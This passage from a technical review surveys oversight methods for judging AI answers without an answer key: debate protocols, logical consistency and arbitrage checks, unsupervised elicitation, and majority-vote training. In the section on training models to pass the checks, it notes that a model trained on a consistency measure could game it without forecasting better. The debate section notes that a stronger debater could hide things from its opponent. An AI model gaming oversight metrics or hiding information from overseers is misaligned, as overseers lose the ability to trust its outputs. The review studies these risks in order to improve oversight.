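3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. A rule agreed in advance works out what these probabilities imply for the whole claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
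5. Alice chooses one part as the new claim, and they repeat the process.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to the gap between that verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. Alice also receives a small opening reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime and splits the candidates for its smallest factor into ten ranges. Bob has run the fast test, so he gives the main claim a probability of zero. He doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he gives each "no factor here" a probability of 90% and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. These figures are consistent with his zero. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If there is no factor in it, which happens nine times in ten, the truth exceeds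 Bob's estimate by 0.1. Otherwise it falls short by 0.9. Alice's expected gain, before scaling by the stakes, is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has held his own without finding the factor. Alice could profit only if she knew more than he did about where it was.

Now suppose that Alice is right and Bob falsely gives her claim a low probability. If he then gives honest, high probabilities to its parts, they contradict his earlier figure and Alice gains. If he keeps lying, she keeps pursuing parts he has underrated until the person judges one true. The stakes grow each round, so this gain outweighs her earlier losses.

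The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. Conversely, for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob, using computing power comparable to hers, who limits her average payoff to

c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

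where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error term. An Alice who is always wrong therefore earns at most η, so training should favour correct answers.

The second half shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him, because the procedure in the proof uses the correct answers, which nobody has. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts, by a factor of more than a billion for ten parts, so each split must have few parts. The guarantee covers average payoffs over many questions, so a low payoff in one debate is not a reliable negative label for that answer.

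### What stability rules out

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning the conclusion would take serious flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies, which gives ρ = 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ = 10.

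If an argument is too unstable, an honest Alice may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false arguments, but it means an overseer may reject correct ones. A correct diagnosis might lose the debate if it depends on every step in a long chain of reasoning, but could win if many separate signs support it.

The original theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes had already objected that the protocol did not solve the original examples of obfuscation and excluded arguments that need every step. The new definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but when every step is necessary, ρ is as large as the number of steps and the protocol is no more efficient than an exhaustive search. Irving added in the same discussion that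 Bob must know what Alice knows, since a much stronger Alice could hide things from him.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice says which parts of her argument are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random to challenge. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are misreported, and a random pick catches one about a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

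With ρ = 4 and five rounds of splitting, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Bob therefore needs thousands of debates to be confident, far fewer than the more than nine billion lowest-level claims the full argument could contain. This guarantee holds for each question separately, and a successful challenge ends with a specific false claim that a person can judge, so this protocol is better suited to labelling individual answers than the earlier one. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Sensitive arguments therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers can assume more about how people judge.

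The only training experiment so far was unsuccessful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from a later run, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

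Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in practice, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence can't establish this, because the models were small and the debates were shallow. They did not test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. An overseer who could get such verdicts reliably would have much less need for the debate.

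## Logical consistency checks

An overseer can prepare questions in advance, rather than make them up during the conversation as a cross-examiner does. The true answers must be related in a known way, and the model gets each question in a separate conversation. For example, the hospital could ask for the chance that its patient will be alive in one year and, separately, in five. Anyone alive after five years was also alive after one, so the five-year chance can't be higher. If the model's estimates are 60% for one year and 70% for five, the doctors can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the disease.

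Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general procedure. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A logical consistency check uses two relations, P and Q. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever P holds. For example, P could be that two questions ask for the same patient's chances of surviving one year and five years, and Q that the second answer is no larger than the first. If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong.

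### Tests on chess, bail and forecasts

Chess engines play far better than people, so no person can reliably grade an engine's rating of a difficult position. But even a novice knows that rotating a board without pawns or castling should not change its rating. Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues found that its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. Letting the engine search eight times as far made failures only three to seven times rarer. A program that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

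They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, using both their real criminal records and altered versions. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail based on the real record but changed its decision when the record was made worse. In a separate test on human rights cases, rewording the fact that a small legal model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

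Forecasts contradicted each other much more often. The table shows the percentage of tests with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
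| Rewording does not change the forecast | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0 | 16.0 | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

The instruction nearly eliminated strong violations of the negation check but did not help with the others.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones still give inconsistent answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 forecasting questions. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but their sum had a mean squared error of 0.047, or a typical miss of about 22 percentage points.

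### Which answer is wrong?

A violation does not show which answer is wrong. If a rule links k answers and only one is wrong, labeling all of them wrong gives a label precision of 1/k, or 50% for a pair. For forecasts, "wrong" means only that a probability differs from the true one, not that the event will turn out the other way.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so these numbers can't both be right. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate.

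Even then, the pair's total squared error falls from 0.04 (0² + 0.2²) to 0.025 (0.05² + 0.15²). This follows from a general theorem that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set reduces their total squared error whatever the outcome. An overseer can therefore use a contradiction to improve a set of forecasts without being able to label any one of them.

The overseer needs more information to tell which answer is wrong. One option is to follow the contradiction to something a person can check. In one of the chess failures, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move. A person can verify that the move let White force checkmate, so the first analysis was wrong.

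Overlapping checks can also help identify which answer is wrong. Suppose the model puts the patient's chance of surviving six months at 85%, one year at 75%, two years at 95% and five years at 50%. The two-year figure conflicts with both earlier ones, while the other three are consistent with each other. This suggests that the two-year figure is wrong, since otherwise both earlier ones must be. The inference assumes that one mistake is more likely than two, which fails if the model underestimated both earlier chances for the same reason.

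A third related question works similarly when the answers are yes or no. Suppose three answers should match, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If one differs from the other two, either it alone is wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or the other two are, with probability e²(1 − e). The odd one out is therefore wrong with probability 1 − e. At an error rate of 20%, that is 80%, compared with 50% for either answer in a contradictory pair. But if the two matching answers share a misconception, the odd one may be the only correct answer, so the questions should approach the matter in different ways.

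The model's written reasoning may also show which answer is weaker. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to revise groups of related forecasts using the reasoning behind them. Its revisions reduced the forecasts' squared error by 9.3%, compared with 2.8% for the smallest correction and 2.7% for a version given the forecasts without the reasoning. A version given ten attempts at the same question, and no related questions, reduced the error by 8.9%, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the reasoning rather than the contradictions. The second model learned from past questions with known outcomes, so this method needs some ground truth.

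### Measuring contradictions by arbitrage

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. Treat these as the prices of two contracts, each paying 1.00 if its statement is true. A trader who sells both to the model receives 1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader owes 1.00 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

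Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit to put ten different checks on one scale. In their version, prices move as the trader trades. Moving a statement's price from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ if the statement proves true, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it proves false. If the model gives a to an event and b to its negation, the largest profit that the trader can guarantee is

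V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and makes a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the trader's profit is 0.057, over five times as large, because the difference between forecasts of 1% and 11% is much more significant than the difference between 50% and 60%.

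Overseers can calculate V immediately, but they can't measure a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested whether consistency predicts the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better for both V and the Brier score. They compared forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. The table shows correlations for some of the checks.

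| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with the forecasters' Brier scores. Part of the correlation probably arises because more capable models do better at most tasks. The same forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

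Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. They measured the guaranteed profit per unit staked at fixed prices, which would be 0.05 for the pair 0.6 and 0.5. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and the ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91). But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have known the outcomes from training.

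These correlations compare one forecaster with another, so they could help an overseer choose between two models. They do not show how well a contradiction identifies a wrong answer within one model's forecasts.

How the overseer asks also affects how incoherent the answers are. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared, so an overseer looking for contradictions has to ask the questions separately. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking increased incoherence, and offering a gut feeling of 70% increased it much more than mentioning having had coffee.

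### Coherent answers can all be false

Suppose the patient has the rare metabolic disease, but the model gives a probability of 100% to Wilson's disease and 0% to its negation. It also gives 100% to "copper is building up in the patient's body", which follows from the diagnosis, and 0% to every rival disease. Its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, and its conditional probabilities multiply as they should. The answers pass every check because they would all be true of a patient who did have Wilson's disease. Only evidence from outside these answers, such as a reliable copper measurement, could show that they are false of this patient.

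Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Real people's judgments can also be consistent but wrong. In one study, annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models can learn consistent errors as readily as the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that when the errors in a small model's training data followed a single false rule, the model preferred the correct answer in only 47% of comparisons. With two competing false rules, the figure rose to 79%. But the total probability of correct answers stayed at about 48%, so the second rule seems only to have split the probability of error between two wrong answers.

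Passing the checks doesn't guarantee coherence, because each check covers only a few answers. Suppose a patient can have only one of three diseases and the model gives each a 50% chance. Any two of these probabilities add up to 100%, which is acceptable, but all three add up to 150%. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking a large set of answers completely is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

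### Searching for the most coherent labels

Some researchers use coherence to produce labels instead of testing answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which labels a whole dataset "true" or "false" without an answer key. It searches for the labels with the highest score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

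where α sets the balance between the two terms. To calculate mutual predictability, a pretrained model estimates the probability of each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels, and the method adds up the logarithms. The score is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model recognises. Labelling everything "true" would also be predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one maths problem.

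The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search continues. The search can return to earlier examples, so it can correct its first random labels.

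Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging GSM8K solutions and TruthfulQA answers. They beat models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. On the blog posts, ICM was right 80% of the time and the annotators 60%. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

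ICM can only find concepts that the pretrained model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate good poems with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this condition, which is that methods like ICM succeed when the pretrained model's prior expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data.

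The score also can't distinguish truth from another concept that the model can predict more easily. Suppose the model predicts each of 100 labels with a probability of 0.8 when answers are labelled by truth, and 0.9 when they are labelled by whether a professor agrees. Mutual predictability is then about −22 for the truth labels and −11 for the professor labels. If neither set contains contradictions, the search favours the professor labels.

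### Features more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this problem and two others in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). Instead of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly relabels the data, using the model's previous labels as examples. They also tested probes, which use a direction in the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. They trained some probes to give a statement and its negation opposite scores, and others on labelled easy questions.

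When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On a set of political statements, nearly every method's labels followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

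Unbalanced training data also caused problems. In one test, methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Their score was the chance that a random safe sequence ranked above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on easy labelled questions scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion one. The hospital would face a similar imbalance if most of its model's diagnoses were correct. The effect varied on maths, where some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every one was right.

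The third problem was questions with no determinate answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping that methods would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Some methods ranked maths solutions well, with scores above 0.8. But every method without the correct labels stayed below 60% on a measure of relative confidence, which is 50% when a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% in the ideal case. Their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that the relabelling method ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

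Combining many probes sometimes helped, as did adding labelled easy questions to the unlabelled hard ones, but neither remedy was reliable. One kind of combined probe followed accuracy instead of political leaning on the political statements, but combining probes did not solve the same problem in a set of online comments. An overseer without ground truth would not see such a failure, because the labels would still look coherent.

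### Training a model to pass the checks

Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with the prices that would remain after an arbitrageur exploited their inconsistencies. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used to adjust its answers, but not reliably on other checks, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained on such a measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting better. For example, answering 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks. It fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, so a varied set of checks is harder to game.

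Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions and added a penalty equal to the profit that an ideal trader could guarantee from its answers. The median profit on negation pairs was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.33 without it. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers stopped tracking the truth, and accuracy on questions that required chained reasoning fell to chance. When the model collapsed, it either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

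The remedy was to penalise wrong probabilities on statements whose truth was known. With this addition, eight of ten runs stayed stable, the contradictions remained rare, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% for training without either penalty. It worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on yes-or-no facts fell to 51% in one of four runs.

Training on real outcomes can improve consistency as a side effect, though not on every check. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model rewarded for accurate forecasts reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall and by 75% on the "A and B" check, but its negation consistency got worse.

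## Disagreement between repeated answers

An overseer can ask a language model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and check whether the answers agree. The model chooses each token partly at random, so its answers can vary. If it is guessing, it will often give a different answer each time.

The overseer first groups the answers by meaning, for example by asking another model whether two answers imply each other. "Wilson's disease" and "hepatolenticular degeneration" then go in the same group. If the answers fall into many groups, the overseer treats the model as unreliable on that question. The overseer can also label the answers in the smaller groups as wrong.

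When repeated answers contradict each other, some must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Suppose the hospital's doctors ask for a diagnosis ten times and get one diagnosis five times, a second three times and a third twice. If the three are incompatible, at least five of the ten answers are wrong, and all ten could be.

### Semantic entropy

The standard measure of this scatter comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In its simplest form, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, then

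semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For the doctors' ten answers, this gives

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The score is zero if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Grouping by meaning matters because wording can vary when the diagnosis does not. If three of the five answers in the largest group said "Wilson's disease", two said "hepatolenticular degeneration", and the doctors counted these as different diagnoses, the score would rise to 1.37.

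Ten identical answers score zero for disagreement even if all of them are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aimed the method only at confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

Asking more often does not remove this blind spot. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why the most common answer may be wrong. The sample may be too small to reveal which answer the model is most likely to give, or that answer may itself be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The majority is right in 79% of samples of 15 and about 98% of samples of 101. If the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 21% and about 2%, so a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain.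 An overseer generally can't distinguish the two cases without outside evidence.

### Errors that recur in every sample

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) tested detectors on these confident errors. The researchers asked two Llama models each question five times and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed, whether right or wrong. The table shows the chance that each detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the researchers' own detector, which examines the model's internal state.

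| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Gradient sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Semantic entropy did better than guessing, probably because the filter left some variation in the answers. It was a weak detector even on the unfiltered questions, where it scored between 0.48 and 0.71 for the same models.

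Gradient sensitivity is based on the hypothesis that a model's knowledge of well-supported facts is more robust than its memorised errors. The detector treats the model's answer as correct and computes the gradient, which describes how training would adjust the model to make that answer more likely. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. A large gradient that changes direction under the noise suggests an error.

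The method needs access to the model's internals and works only for answers that name something specific, such as a person. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may reject rare facts, because a model may have memorised these from only a few examples. For example, it could reject a correct diagnosis of a rare metabolic disease.

Recurring errors also arise within long answers. A model that invents a birthplace for someone may then invent a school in the same town, which follows naturally from the first claim. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

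Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty jumps when it starts to fabricate but halves within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model lasts longer. Using the stronger model to steer the weaker one away from the words on which they disagreed most unevenly removed 35% to 74% of later false claims. But an overseer without ground truth may also lack a stronger model.

### Majority votes as training labels

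Developers can also use repeated answers to train a model without an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a widely used method, the model answers each question many times. The most common answer counts as correct, and every other answer receives a negative label.

Suppose the patient has the rare metabolic disease and the policy gives the ten diagnoses below. The last column shows the training signal under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.

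| Diagnosis | Answers | In fact | Label from the vote | Training signal per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's disease | 5 | Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| Autoimmune hepatitis | 3 | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Rare metabolic disease | 2 | Correct | Wrong | −1 |

Training makes the model more likely to answer Wilson's disease and less likely to give the correct diagnosis, so the next vote will probably favor Wilson's disease by a wider margin. Three of the five negative labels fall on wrong answers, so label precision is 60%. If the majority had been right, all five labels would have been correct.

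GRPO also reinforces each answer that matches the majority vote most strongly when the vote is least reliable. If a share f of the answers agrees with the vote, each of them receives a signal of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1 when half of the answers agree and 2 when only a fifth do.

### Accuracy rises and then collapses

Training on majority votes usually helps at first. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, though at different times. The paper's explanation is that these methods strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only where its confident answers tend to be right.

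Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to the wrong votes. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with correct labels, with all the majority votes, and with only the correct majority votes. When trained on all the votes, the models improved and then deteriorated rapidly, and the votes had been getting less accurate before the drop. Training stayed stable when the wrong votes were removed. Removing them required the answer key, so an overseer without one could not use this remedy.

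A limited number of correct labels can help, but the choice of questions matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained one small classifier to predict which votes were reliable and another to predict where a correct label would change the training signal most. They obtained correct labels for a fifth of the questions, kept the votes that seemed reliable and dropped the rest. The largest model then averaged 43.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, close to the 44.6% it reached with correct labels for every question. Majority votes alone gave 36.5%, and adding correct labels for a random fifth gave 35.5%, probably because training still used the remaining wrong votes.

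### Penalising only rare and uncertain answers

A vote can identify some wrong answers even when it can't identify the right one. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, built a method called SCRL on this idea. It labels an answer correct only if at least 37.5% of the samples give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It labels an answer wrong only if both of these conditions hold:

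- Fewer than 12.5% of the samples give the answer.
- The model was at least as uncertain when writing it as it was on average for that question, judging by the entropy of its next-token probabilities.

Other answers get no label, although a small extra term favours answers that the model wrote with less uncertainty.

In the hospital's example, neither minority diagnosis is rare enough for SCRL to label it negative. But Wilson's disease, the wrong diagnosis, has 50% of the votes and leads by 20 points, so SCRL still rewards it, and GRPO then lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis. SCRL therefore protects against weak majorities, but it can still reward a wrong answer that has a strong majority.

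The table shows accuracy after training with 32 samples per question. The average covers these three benchmarks and two others.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva (science problems) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 49.3 |

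Most of the larger model's average gain comes from Minerva, where TTRL broke down during training. Without Minerva, the gain is about 2.8 points. When Yan and colleagues removed the negative labels, the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 1.2%. When they kept the labels but dropped the uncertainty condition, the score was 3.6%.

The negative labels were almost all correct when the smaller model trained on AMC, another set of competition problems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model started at only 23% accuracy on these problems, and most rare answers from such a model are wrong anyway. A harder test would use questions where the correct answer is often the rare one.

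SCRL did worse than TTRL when the smaller model trained on Minerva. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of physics and to the many equivalent ways of writing an answer, which split the correct votes so that few answers met the threshold for a reward. The same splitting could make a correct answer rare enough to receive a negative label.

### Penalising every answer when no answer leads

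*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) sometimes labels every answer to a question as wrong. It samples 16 answers per question and changes majority-vote training in three ways. It gives every distinct answer some credit, with more credit for answers that get more votes. If the most common answer has fewer than three votes, it penalizes all the answers. It also gives less weight throughout training to questions the original model answered inconsistently.

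The blanket penalty has a guaranteed minimum label precision. If no answer has more than two of the 16 votes, at most two of the 16 answers are correct, so at least 14 of the 16 negative labels (87.5%) are right. This assumes that the overseer has grouped equivalent answers correctly.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four mathematics and two science benchmarks.

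| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 |
| RESTRAIN without the blanket penalty | 42.1 |
| RESTRAIN with majority votes in place of shared credit | 37.5 |
| Correct labels | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN nearly matched training on correct labels, partly because it scored higher on the two science benchmarks. On the four mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for correct labels. With a second model, its overall average was 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for correct labels.

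Accuracy was highest with a threshold of three votes and dropped with two, five or eight. Doubling the penalty also caused a sharp decline. Yu and colleagues could compare settings because their benchmarks had answer keys. An overseer without an answer key would have to guess the settings or borrow them from another task.

A different remedy is to reward variety, so that a correct minority answer stays among the samples. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers to TTRL on MATH-500. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt. They also prove, in a simplified model, that exploration that treats all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. The bonus is therefore most useful if the overseer has another way to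 identify the correct answer, such as a laboratory test for each disease the model names.

### When wrong votes cancel out

A wrong vote harms training less than the hospital's example suggests, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). Training combines the signals from many questions into one update to the model. In the paper's measurements, a question's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so the other questions largely determine whether that answer improves.

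Suppose 256 questions each contribute one unit in a useful direction, and 64 of them have wrong votes that each add five units of error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, leaving about 5 × √64 = 40 units, far less than the 256 useful units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 5 × 64 = 320 units, which is more than the useful total.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping some correct labels at random and others by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the one from correct labels. The cosine is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

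| Labels | Answers with a wrong label | Cosine with correct-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random label flips left the direction intact, but the same number of systematic flips mostly destroyed it. Majority-vote errors behaved like random flips in all five models that Wilson and colleagues examined.

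Training on majority votes could even correct wrong majority answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, none of which it was deliberately trained on. After 20 steps of this training, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on correct labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of the model's most common answer on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than random errors would. Wilson and colleagues analysed only 20 steps, but Yu and colleagues saw TTRL collapse on the same base model after about 50 steps, though with different training problems. The errors may therefore cancel out early in training and reinforce each other later.

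Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of how this could happen. Part of a model's behaviour affects many questions at once, such as a preference for a particular number as the answer. While the model is undecided, a slight preference of this kind tips some votes, and training on those votes strengthens it. Meanwhile, the model is also settling on a separate answer to each question, which takes longer when there are more questions. Ding's estimate of the number of questions above which the shared preference wins is

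N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

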